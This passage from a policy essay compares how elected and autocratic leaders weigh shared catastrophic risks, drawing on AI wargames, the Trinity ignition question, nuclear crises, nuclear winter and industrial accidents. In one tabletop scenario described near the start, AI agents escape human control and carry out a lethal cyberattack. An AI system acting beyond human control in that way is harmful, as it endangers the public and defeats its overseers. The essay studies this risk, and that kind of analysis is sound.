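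The players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing. All the players advised the same president about the same events, so the type of regime cannot explain their disagreement. Differences in how much they feared China and how dangerous they thought AI was can explain it, although some players may have chosen a policy first and found reasons for it afterwards.

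A second scenario starts after the harm has occurred. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, describe four runs in which a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and water systems and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, nobody knows who is responsible. Players said that if China had done it, the attack would be an act of war, and the United States should try to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI system had escaped human control, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both.

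In the scenario, a week passes before investigators confirm that the attackers were AI agents acting on their own. The findings about leaders who start wars could matter a great deal during that week, even though nobody intended the accident. A leader who is quick to use force might attack the wrong culprit and so lose the help needed to contain the real one. Players leaned towards more aggressive responses when they were unsure whether further attacks were coming.

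More recent exercises also focus on how people respond to a crisis. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), also writing in the *Infinite Potential* series, ran ten exercises with 119 participants in which the accidental release of an AI-designed virus caused a pandemic. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Scenarios like these show more about how officials handle a crisis than about how much risk they would accept beforehand to win a race.

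### How closely the players resemble leaders

RAND's players are the closest to real decision-makers, but few have held high office. Of the 50 people who played the scenario with the Los Angeles attack, 7 were current or former senior government leaders, 10 were current or former staff, and 33 were analysts. All the players, including the leaders, knew that nobody would die if they were wrong.

Students and online volunteers are even less like heads of government, but experiments with them can show that a dangerous race does not require unusual people. Barrett and Dannenberg's students had no army or hated rival, yet they broke their pledges to save a few euros. So putting cautious, accountable leaders in charge might not be enough to prevent a race.

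A taste for risk could still matter in a leader who has risked his life to take power, even if it hardly matters among ordinary volunteers. The volunteers in the AI race experiment probably varied much less in this trait than rulers do, and the boldest gamble they were offered paid at most £1.40.

The experiments also removed most of what separates a personalist regime from other governments. The players were anonymous, so nobody could punish them afterwards. They all received the same accurate information, so no official could hide the odds from them out of fear. Players could still fear a rival or simply want to win, so the rival's behaviour unsurprisingly stood out as a cause of recklessness.

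Researchers could add the missing conditions by letting a setback ruin both racers and including other players who see the result and can dismiss only one of the racers. If the racer who can't be dismissed took more risks only when a setback was survivable, that would support the prediction about escape from punishment. To test whether advisers stay silent, researchers could tell the true odds only to an adviser whose bonus depends on the racer's goodwill, and measure how often the adviser warns the racer.

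## How leaders acted when warned of a danger to everyone

No experiment can expose its players to a real risk of ending the world, but a few people in government have had to make decisions that they thought might end it. During the Second World War, physicists feared that an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. During the Cold War, leaders threatened one another with a war that neither side could have controlled. From 1983, scientists warned that smoke from such a war could cause famine even in the winning country.

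### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that the explosion would produce heat without precedent on Earth. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the fear was that this heat might make nuclei in the air or the oceans fuse, and that the energy they released might spread the reaction around the planet.

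Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton. The two men discussed the danger at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and decided that they needed more experiments (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. He recalled in a 1991 interview that he found it "just incredibly unlikely" (Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

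The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Very hot air loses energy as radiation, most of which escapes because the atmosphere is transparent to it. In a secret 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues calculated that the losses would exceed the gains at any temperature, even if nitrogen fused much more easily than they expected.

However, nobody had measured how easily nitrogen fuses, so Wiescher and Langanke conclude that the physicists could not strictly rule out ignition before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure it in the early 1950s, without telling the experimenters what the data were for. Nitrogen fused less easily than Teller had assumed.

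The physicists were right, but Ord doubts their confidence was justified. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people checking the danger wanted their country to have the bomb. In 1954, scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first atomic bombs, expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 5 megatons. The explosion was three times as large because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. At the earlier Trinity test, the chemist George Kistiakowsky ignored the official estimates and expected about 1 kiloton, so he watched from an earth mound five miles away. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the yield was 18.6 kilotons.

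### An acceptable chance of ending the world

In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published a conversation with Compton about the decision. In a passage reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton says he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Buck wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

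Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, cannot see how any calculation could have produced the figure attributed to Compton, since the 1946 report contains no probability. When Kent asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had earlier written that Buck completely misunderstood Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because Compton never corrected Buck's article. Later writers have added to the confusion, including Horgan, who gives the figure as one in three million, a ninth of the original.

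If Compton meant what Buck reported, he was willing to accept a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, which is a larger risk than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that chance equals about 7,000 deaths on average. The war was killing more people than that every day, and someone who counted only the living might have accepted the risk to end the war a day sooner. Kent compares this risk with government radiation standards. Even without counting future generations, those standards would limit the chance of a global catastrophe to about one in a million billion per year.

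Accounts of Enrico Fermi, another leading physicist on the project, also conflict. Just before the test, Fermi offered to take bets on whether it would ignite the atmosphere. Bethe took this as a joke to relieve the tension. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner who became a critic of nuclear weapons, told The Real News Network that Fermi saw around a 10% chance that the physicists had missed some disastrous effect. Bethe is the better witness because he worked with Fermi, but he was also tired of the story and wanted "to kill it once more".

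Physicists can set a careless standard even when they have no enemy to race against. Around 1999, a group assessed whether a new American particle collider could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. They had strong theoretical reasons to think it could not. But they also wrote that evidence from the Moon's survival left "a comfortable margin of error", although on one set of assumptions it showed only that the chance was below about one in 10,000. They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. Kent understands that the government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first version of the assessment.

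### What Truman and Hitler heard

None of these accounts describes anyone telling Roosevelt or Truman that the bomb might ignite the air. Physicists and project managers settled the matter among themselves. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog points out that Roosevelt never told Truman about the bomb. Truman became president only three months before the test.

Ellsberg told The Real News Network that two other warnings never reached Truman. In the spring of 1945, a committee of project scientists under James Franck argued that using the bomb on Japan would start a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. The physicist Leo Szilard organised a petition against using it. Ellsberg blames General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, for holding back the committee's advice. Secrecy and one determined manager were enough to keep bad news from an elected president, although silenced advice is supposed to be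 a weakness of dictators, whose officials are afraid of them.

Hitler, by contrast, heard that a nuclear reaction might get out of control. The physicist Werner Heisenberg spoke to military commanders and to Albert Speer, the armaments minister, on 4 June 1942 (the date given by Physics Today). Speer asked whether scientists could be certain of controlling a chain reaction, and Heisenberg gave no final answer. Ord quotes Speer's recollection that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the Earth under his rule becoming a glowing star. Hitler also joked about it and said he would certainly not live to see it.

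Ellsberg believes this fear was one of Hitler's reasons for not building a bomb, which would make the dictator more cautious than the democracy. The evidence is thin because it depends on the memory of Speer, who also wrote that Hitler saw little benefit in nuclear research. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) concludes that Germany never started a bomb programme. Its scientists did not understand how a bomb would work, and nobody asked them for the information needed to decide whether to build one. Hitler did not expect to have the weapon, so he gave up very little by disliking its danger.

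### Why the test went ahead

The United States funded its atomic bomb project because it feared a German bomb. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it hard to imagine the country spending so much without the German uranium project and credible reports about it. Knowing little about what the Germans were doing also led the Americans into more dangerous work. After their first reactor succeeded in late 1942, some of them feared that Germany might already be storing radioactive material to poison Allied food. By mid-1943, Ord writes, they were working out which substances would poison people most effectively. They stopped after deciding that Germany was unlikely to attempt such an attack.

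Rivalry also weakened the case for stopping. If Teller had been right, a German bomb would have ignited the air too, so ending the American project would not have removed the danger.

Rivalry with Germany had started the project, but by July 1945 that reason had gone and the work continued. Germany had surrendered two months earlier, and according to Ellsberg the British had concluded by the autumn of 1944 that there was no German bomb programme. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he heard this. Ellsberg says no one else left, and that the scientists worked harder after Germany's defeat. The war with Japan was still going on. Isegoria's *At no time was there any idea of testing the gun-type bomb* (2025), which quotes Groves's memoirs, says planning for Trinity began in the spring of 1944.

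Before the Trinity test, a small group decided, correctly but in secret, that a danger to everyone was too small to matter. The people who had done the calculations thought the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and Bethe remembered worrying only that a component he had helped design would fail. Trinity is therefore a poor example of leaders knowingly risking the world.

### Threats that leave something to chance

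In nuclear crises, leaders have deliberately raised a shared danger. A rival may not believe a state's threat to start a nuclear war, because the war would destroy that state too. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how such a threat can still work. A state can put its bombers on alert or stop ships at sea, for example, which makes war more likely to start through a mistake or a local commander's decision. It then lets the danger continue until the other side gives way. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

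Suppose each of two leaders would lose 1,000 points in a nuclear war. By backing down, the first would lose 10 points and the second 5. The first leader will stand firm as long as the chance of war is below 1%, and the second as long as it is below 0.5%. If the first leader raises the chance to 0.7%, the second does better to back down. But neither knows the other's limit for certain, and finding it means exposing both countries and their neighbours to the risk of a war that nobody wants.

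The research on war therefore already includes some shared accident risk. Any leader who starts a dispute with a nuclear power accepts a small chance of an accidental catastrophe, so the findings about belligerent leaders are more relevant to AI than they would be if wars and accidents were entirely separate. An important difference is that leaders in a crisis can use the danger to frighten a rival, whereas the danger in an AI race is mostly a by-product of speed, which leaders would gladly avoid if they could go just as fast without it.

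The most dangerous of these crises began in October 1962, when American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy sent the navy to stop more weapons from arriving. He also promised "a full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union if anyone launched a missile from the island (quoted in The National). On 27 October, Soviet officers shot down an American plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The same day, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Any of these incidents could have led to a war that neither Kennedy nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had ordered.

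Kennedy later told his adviser Theodore Sorensen that he had put the odds of war between one in three and even. Both men ran this risk although other people could remove them from power, as Khrushchev's colleagues did two years later. The domestic audience did not clearly favour caution either. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles partly because Kennedy agreed to take American ones out of Turkey, a concession Kennedy insisted on keeping secret because it would have hurt him at home and with his allies. The Arms Control Association's review of Ellsberg's book concludes that nuclear weapons endanger civilisation even when unusually responsible and cautious leaders control them.

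Cuban leader Fidel Castro was the least constrained of the three and the most willing to see nuclear weapons used. During the crisis he wrote to Khrushchev urging a first nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba. Khrushchev rejected the idea. Castro had won power through a guerrilla war less than four years earlier, so his letter fits the research on leaders who start conflicts. But he expected an invasion within days, which would probably have ended his rule and perhaps his life whatever the Soviet Union did. An elected leader in the same position might also have felt they had little left to lose.

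### Eisenhower's secret orders

Kennedy's predecessor, Dwight Eisenhower, made a decision that more closely resembles an AI race, because he could not use the added danger to frighten anyone. He gave American commanders in Europe advance permission to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded and they could not reach him. This made both a successful quick defence and an accidental nuclear war more likely. Stafford and colleagues note that Eisenhower knew "something foolish down the chain of command" could start one. They infer that he wanted only to improve the chance of winning a war, because he kept the arrangement secret and so it could not deter the Soviet Union.

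Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for RAND, found that senior commanders had passed permission to use nuclear weapons down to their subordinates, according to the book blog Mal Warwick on Books. He met an Air Force major at a small base in Korea who could have started a nuclear war by mistaking a radio blackout for a Soviet attack.

The Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes how such a mistake might have grown. In practice alerts, pilots started their engines but never took off. Ellsberg thought a real order to take off would have convinced them that war had begun, and that they might then have attacked without further orders. At the time, there was no prepared message for calling them back, and radio contact across the Pacific often failed for long periods.

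Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines*, report that the Soviet Union made a similar choice. It built Dead Hand, a system meant to launch its remaining missiles if an attack killed its leaders, and also kept the system secret for a long time.

Eisenhower, an elected president and former general, understood the danger and accepted it for a military advantage. Voters could have punished him only if they had known about it. The prospect of losing office can deter a leader from taking risks that others will discover, but much of what determines the safety of a weapon or an AI system happens out of public view.

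### Nuclear winter

The warning about nuclear winter was public from the start. In *Science* in December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated how smoke and dust from a war using several thousand megatons of nuclear weapons would affect the climate. Land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons used on cities might bring months of frost in summer. An attacker could therefore destroy itself even if the other side did not retaliate.

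In a book extract published by WTTW, Ellsberg writes that the United States did not set out to acquire the means to end civilisation. It built its arsenal to destroy targets in the Soviet Union, and for decades its planners did not know what the smoke might do.

Other scientists soon disputed the size of the effect. The 1983 model left out the winds and the warmth of the oceans. In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a fuller model and found much milder cooling, though still enough to seriously threaten harvests. From 2007, Alan Robock and others ran newer climate models in which the smoke stayed in the air for years. Researchers still disagree about how much smoke burning cities would produce. American officials took the question seriously enough to fund research, including *Nuclear Winter Source-Term Studies*, which examined whether warheads would ignite the vegetation around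 missile silos.

Estimates of the harm vary just as widely. Ellsberg told Wiblin and Harris that a few hundred weapons used on cities could cut sunlight by about 70%, and that perhaps 1% of humanity would survive the famine. Ord thinks extinction is possible but says nobody knows how severe the cooling would be or how long it would last.

Nuclear winter is the closest historical case to the danger from AI, because the harm would fall on everyone, nobody could see it in advance, and experts disagreed about whether it was real. *Today's AI Threat*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also compares AI with nuclear winter, but on the grounds that AI will disrupt global systems in complicated and uncertain ways rather than in a single blow. The comparison is weak in one respect, because nuclear winter can happen only after a nuclear war. A leader who already wanted to avoid that war did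 not have to give up anything more to avoid the winter.

Both superpowers' leaders said the warning of nuclear winter had impressed them. In an interview with the *New York Times* in February 1985, Ronald Reagan mentioned nuclear winter and recalled the "year without a summer" that followed a volcanic eruption in the nineteenth century. He asked what a nuclear war would do if one volcano could do that. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the scientists' models had been a great stimulus to act. The two countries agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles in 1987 and to cut their long-range weapons in 1991.

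But Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years before 1983, and in that interview he was defending his plan for a missile shield. In March 1985, the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter was possible but was no reason to change American policy. Gorbachev was speaking many years later, and he also had to rescue a failing economy from the cost of the arms race.

Gorbachev's conduct over biological weapons also makes it harder to believe that a warning of shared disaster was enough to make him act. The Soviet Union had secretly kept a huge programme, including large stocks of smallpox, because its leaders were sure that the Americans were cheating on the treaty that banned such weapons. A smallpox escape could have killed people in any country. According to Ellsberg, Gorbachev told the epidemiologist Larry Brilliant that he was ashamed of continuing the programme, but had done so because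 the military threatened to overthrow him if he stopped. The story has passed through several people, and Gorbachev had reason to blame his generals. If it is true, pressure from people who could remove him made him less careful.

The warning about nuclear winter probably gave two leaders who already wanted fewer weapons another argument for cutting them. There is no good evidence that it changed the mind of any leader who wanted more.

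### Leaders who could be removed and leaders who could not

| Decision-maker | Who could remove them | Did those people know of the danger? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers of the bomb project, 1945 | The president | Apparently not | Tested the bomb |
| Hitler, 1942 | No group of insiders | Some officials did | Did not start a bomb programme |
| Eisenhower, 1950s | Voters and Congress | Voters did not | Delegated the use of nuclear weapons |
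| Kennedy, 1962 | Voters and Congress | Yes, in outline | Raised the risk of war, then compromised |
| Khrushchev, 1962 | Party colleagues | Yes, in outline | Sent the missiles, then withdrew them |
| Castro, 1962 | No group of insiders | Unclear | Urged a nuclear strike if Cuba was invaded |
| Reagan, 1980s | Voters and Congress | Yes | Expanded the arsenal, then agreed to cuts |
| Gorbachev, 1980s | Party and army | Yes | Agreed to cuts but kept biological weapons |

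Leaders who could be removed from office took most of the risks in the table, mainly because they made most of the decisions. The table shows that being removable does not make a leader safe, but it cannot show whether removable leaders are safer than dictators.

The only cases for that comparison are Hitler, who acted cautiously, and Castro, who acted recklessly. If unconstrained leaders acted recklessly in 20% of such situations, two cases would include one reckless leader and one cautious one 32% of the time. The figure would be the same if they acted recklessly in 80% of such situations, so these two cases can't show whether such leaders are usually careful or usually reckless. Hitler's case is also weak evidence of caution, because he expected little from the bomb.

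The cases also differ in ways that matter as much as regime type. Castro expected an invasion, while Hitler in 1942 was considering a research project whose results were far off. Speer risked little by bringing Hitler bad news about a weapon he hardly wanted, so we can't infer from their conversation that officials would have warned Hitler about a weapon he was determined to build.

The table also has survivorship bias, because no one would be left to record a case in which a leader ignored a warning and destroyed humanity. Humanity survived every gamble with extinction that we can study, so the outcomes are weak evidence of how dangerous the decisions were.

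## Accident records of democracies and autocracies

Industrial accidents are better documented than gambles with extinction, and they test two of the six mechanisms more directly than wars do. If officials in dictatorships are afraid to report bad news (silenced advice) and their rulers are not punished for failures (escape from punishment), then dictatorships should have more accidents, worse ones, or both.

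### The argument about China

Drexel and Kelley (2023) make the best-known version of this prediction for AI in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, a Foreign Affairs article. They argue that the danger of AI accidents is greater in China than anywhere else. Both worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Drexel and Kelley start their argument with censorship. Chinese censors suppress news of accidents and officials falsify death tolls, so the public forgets accidents and cannot demand reform, which they call "disaster amnesia". By contrast, when a train carrying chemicals derailed in Ohio in 2023, the news coverage led legislators to work on new safety rules. Businesses that face little penalty for their mistakes take more risks, and people who seldom hear of technology failing trust it more. In a 2022 survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents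 thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35% of Americans.

China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030 adds to the danger, because Drexel and Kelley expect a challenger to accept more risk than a country that is already ahead. When something goes wrong, officials hide it to protect their careers, which delays containment. China had its first recorded COVID case in December 2019 but did not acknowledge that the virus spread between people until 20 January 2020. By then, seven million people had travelled out of Wuhan.

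CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), which Drexel wrote with Caleb Withers, repeats the conclusion and refers to an "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China".

Much of this has little to do with dictatorship. A country that is behind may take risks whoever governs it, as in some of the formal models. The survey doesn't show that censorship makes people optimistic either. As Drexel and Kelley themselves point out, China escaped from poverty while its technology advanced, which could also explain the optimism.

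The claim about bad news does depend on dictatorship. Fear and censorship could help cause an accident by keeping a known danger from the people who could remove it. They could also make an accident worse by delaying the response. With AI, the delay matters only if people would have had time to contain the system, but a hidden warning matters for accidents of any size. Drexel and Kelley take nearly all their examples of calamity from autocracies, so they cannot show that elected governments are better at passing on warnings or responding quickly.

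### Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, during a safety test. The operators had let the power fall too low, then tried to raise it by pulling out most of the control rods, which slow the reaction. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods started to go back in, but each had a graphite section below it that pushed water out of the bottom of the core on the way down. Water absorbs many more neutrons than graphite does, so for the first few seconds the shutdown sped up the reaction there.

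Soviet engineers had seen this effect in 1983, while starting up a reactor of the same type in Lithuania. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the UN's atomic energy agency, reassessed the accident in 1992. It found that the designers had told other plants about the flaw and promised to correct it, but never did. The precautions they recommended did not reach the operating instructions. Apparently the experts thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. Someone did report the flaw, so fear of reporting bad news explains less of the accident than one might expect. Secrecy probably did more harm after 1975, when some of the fuel was damaged in a reactor of the same type near Leningrad and staff at other plants learned little about it.

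Concealment did much more damage after the explosion. The authorities waited some 36 hours before evacuating the about 49,000 people who lived in Pripyat, the town beside the plant. They told the public nothing until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. In the following weeks, many children drank milk containing radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. By 2005, doctors had found more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people exposed as children or teenagers. Most were curable, but a prompt ban on the milk would have prevented many of them.

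Sweden found out because radiation crosses borders and instruments can detect it. A failed safety test inside an AI laboratory leaves no such trace.

The accident at Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people in the Urals, was far smaller. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed infected meat, and the KGB, the secret police, took away hospital records. The American biologist Matthew Meselson at first found the story about the meat plausible. In 1992, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's party chief in 1979, admitted that the military was responsible. In 1994, a team led by Meselson showed that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

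Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, writes in the memoir *Biohazard* that a technician took out a clogged filter and left a note, but nobody entered it in the logbook, so the next shift started the machinery without a filter. Alibek was not there and heard this from others. If this account is right, the immediate cause of the accident was a slip that could have happened anywhere. Secrecy is still part of the explanation, because the laboratory was making a weapon banned by treaty, so no outside inspector could visit it.

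Some people probably died because of the lie about the meat. Some victims fell ill more than a month after breathing in the spores, so there was time to give antibiotics to everyone who had been downwind. Civilian doctors could not know who those people were, because the army did not tell them where the anthrax had come from.

### Accidents under elected governments

Five days before the Sverdlovsk leak, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators there had made the same mistake without serious harm. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors wrote a memo warning of the danger, but the company had not yet warned its customers when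 the accident happened. This resembles the treatment of the Chernobyl flaw, even though engineers in the United States had no reason to fear the secret police.

Inspectors from the American parent company of a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, listed serious hazards there in 1982, and the journalist Rajkumar Keswani published several newspaper articles predicting a disaster. The factory kept running with some safety equipment switched off, and in December 1984 it leaked about 40 tonnes of poisonous gas. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, and other estimates are several times higher. Within weeks, the party in power won every seat in the state at a general election. Sympathy after the assassination of the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, probably explains most of that victory, but it shows that voters may punish a government very little for one accident, even a terrible one.

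The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan was protected against tsunamis of up to 5.7 metres. In 2008, its owner, TEPCO, received a calculation that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, but managers asked for more research before building any new defences. A wave of about that height hit the plant in March 2011, and three reactors melted down. A parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between TEPCO and its regulators, and a habit of deference to authority. On the first evening, the government ordered the nearest residents to leave, but TEPCO took two months to confirm that the fuel had melted.

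Fukushima also supports part of what Drexel and Kelley say about public memory. According to Just Security (2025), it is the only nuclear accident besides Chernobyl with the highest severity rating. Support for nuclear power fell around the world, Japan halted its plans for new reactors, and Germany eventually shut down its nuclear plants. But abandoning a technology is different from learning to run it safely, and Germany became more dependent on Russian fuel.

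An older British accident is closer to an AI race. In 1957, a reactor caught fire at Windscale, where an elected government had taken risks to make material for a hydrogen bomb quickly and keep up in the arms race. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, an industry guide, says that nobody outside the plant died, though later researchers have estimated that the fallout caused some cancers. Officials banned the sale of local milk within days, which Soviet officials failed to do in time after Chernobyl. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wanted a nuclear agreement with the United States to help Britain keep up, and he withheld the full report for fear that it would spoil the agreement. The report came out thirty years later.

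| Accident | Type of government | Was the danger known beforehand? | When did the public hear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale, 1957 | Elected | In part | Within about a day, but the full report took 30 years |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Elected | Yes, from the Ohio plant | The same day, though the company played it down |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Party dictatorship | Unclear | Officials admitted the cause after 13 years |
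| Bhopal, 1984 | Elected | Yes, from inspectors and the press | At once, from the gas itself |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Party dictatorship | Yes, from tests in 1983 | After almost three days |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Elected | Yes, from a calculation in 2008 | The same day, but TEPCO confirmed the meltdowns after two months |

These six famous accidents show that organisations under elected governments also fail to act on warnings, usually because acting would cost money or cause delays. The two kinds of government differ more clearly after an accident, in how long officials can keep up a false story. Six famous cases cannot show how often accidents happen under each kind of government.

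Laboratory leaks show the same difference. In 1978, the year before the Sverdlovsk leak, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England caught smallpox. An inquiry found poor safety practices in the university's smallpox laboratory. But once doctors recognised the disease, they disclosed it, then traced and vaccinated several hundred people. The photographer died, and her mother was the only other person infected.

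### What the statistics measure

Large datasets avoid relying on famous cases, but most cover natural disasters. Matthew Kahn's *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005) compared 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

Crikey, an Australian news site, illustrates Kahn's findings with two earthquakes in 2010. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed an estimated 300,000 people in Haiti, while a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile released about 500 times as much energy and killed around 550. But both countries had elected presidents, so the contrast has more to do with wealth, competent government and the distance to the nearest big city than with democracy.

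The harm from natural disasters depends mostly on building rules and rescue services. Technological disasters, such as explosions and transport accidents, are closer to AI accidents because people cause them. Yamamura (2011), in *Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters*, examined 98 countries and found that corruption makes these disasters more likely. For example, officials may sell licences to unqualified people, or spend on new construction instead of maintenance because it brings in more bribes. The analysis compares each country with itself over time, so it cannot show whether democracies are safer in general.

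Other studies also point to causes of accidents that democracies and autocracies can share. *Predictors of Societal Accident Proneness Across 92 Countries* (2016) compared road deaths, workplace deaths and airline safety, and found that countries that did badly on one measure tended to do badly on the others. Less corruption and more education predicted fewer accidents. In *Dying for Globalization?* (2017), Blanton and Peksen studied 137 countries from 1971 to 2012 and found more major industrial accidents in those whose economies were more open to the world. None of these studies directly tests whether democracies have fewer industrial accidents than dictatorships.

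A comparison of companies within China gives better evidence about punishment. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, found that workers died at higher rates in firms that had a former senior official among their top executives. These firms had few safety inspections, if any. After a fatal accident, however, their share prices fell and the connected executives often left. The connections seem to have helped the firms avoid safety rules more than punishment, and the prospect of punishment did not make them as careful as other firms. An AI company with political connections might likewise avoid a safety test without expecting anyone to rescue it after a disaster. This could happen in the United States as well as in China.

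### Accidents missing from the record

All these comparisons depend on someone reporting the accident. In *Can we prevent disasters using socioeconomic and political policy tools?*, Tselios and Tompkins analysed disasters in 224 countries between 1960 and 2016. To their surprise, they found weak evidence that natural disasters become more likely as a country's citizens gain freedom to speak and choose their government. New Zealand, Switzerland and Canada had high disaster risk in their data, while Turkmenistan, Eritrea and Syria had low risk.

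Tselios and Tompkins suspect a problem with the measures of governance. Missing reports seem at least as likely an explanation, since a free press can make it harder to leave floods out of the statistics. Their data source counts an event as a disaster if, for instance, at least ten people are *reported* killed.

The resulting bias can reverse a comparison. Suppose an open country has 100 serious accidents and reports 90 of them, while a secretive one has 200 and reports 80. The secretive country would look slightly safer despite having twice as many accidents. A list of nuclear accidents compiled in 1960 would have had this kind of bias. It would have included the Windscale fire in Britain but not the explosion of a nuclear waste tank near the Soviet town of Kyshtym eleven days earlier. The explosion released more radioactivity than the fire, but the Soviet government did not acknowledge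 it until 1989.

Fisman and Wang found signs of this kind of manipulation in a second study, *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017). From 2004, China's central government set each province annual "death ceilings" for several kinds of accident, and officials who exceeded them risked losing promotions. Many more provinces reported deaths just below a ceiling than just above it. Real accident deaths would not drop off so sharply at an official limit, so some officials were probably adjusting the figures.

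A simple calculation shows why stricter punishment can have this effect. Suppose an official loses 10 points for reporting an accident and 30 for hiding it if someone exposes the lie. The official does better to hide the accident if the chance of exposure is below one in three. If the government doubles the penalty for accidents to 20, that threshold rises to two in three. An official whose lies journalists would expose four times in five reports the accident under either penalty, but if censorship has cut the chance to one in two, the official reports it under the lower penalty and hides it under the higher one.

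This complicates the prediction about escape from punishment. A dictator who punishes subordinates severely for accidents may make them more careful, but also learns less about the accidents they still have. Trying to enforce safety can therefore worsen the problem of silenced advice.

### Personal rule or autocracy in general?

The war findings single out personalist regimes, but Weeks's coding does not class the Soviet Union of 1979 and 1986 as one, because senior party officials could remove their leader. Officials still hid the accidents of both years. At a meeting of the party leadership in July 1986, Gorbachev complained that experts and ministers had been assuring the leadership for thirty years that the reactors were safe. Bad news can evidently fail to reach the top even in a regime that is not personalist. A party committee that would restrain a leader from starting a war may also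 not want to expose an accident, because the scandal would embarrass its members too.

Some evidence suggests that personal rule makes disasters deadlier. Keefer, Neumayer and Plumper (2010), in *Earthquake propensity and the politics of mortality prevention*, studied deaths in earthquakes between 1960 and 2005, controlling for their strength and location. Countries with frequent earthquakes generally prepare for them, but autocracies whose ruling parties had weak institutions prepared less than those whose parties had strong institutions, and more people died. However, a weak ruling party is only a rough proxy for a ruler nobody can remove, and the study concerns a government's incentive to protect people, not whether officials dare to speak.

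In China, Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, a rush to collectivise farms and expand steel production, led to a famine that killed about 30 million people, according to Drexel and Kelley. Local officials reported harvests that did not exist. In 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, told Mao in a private letter that the policy was causing serious problems. Mao dismissed him and attacked others who agreed with him, and the famine grew worse.

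Later Chinese leaders shared power more widely, but officials still covered up the spread of HIV through the blood trade in the 1990s, and the SARS epidemic for about four months from late 2002. Xi Jinping had concentrated more power than his recent predecessors by the time COVID broke out, yet by Drexel and Kelley's dates, China took at most seven weeks to acknowledge that the disease spread between people. If more personal rule meant longer cover-ups, this delay should have been longer than the one for SARS. The reporting system China built after SARS may partly explain why it was shorter, and COVID also spread too fast to hide for long.

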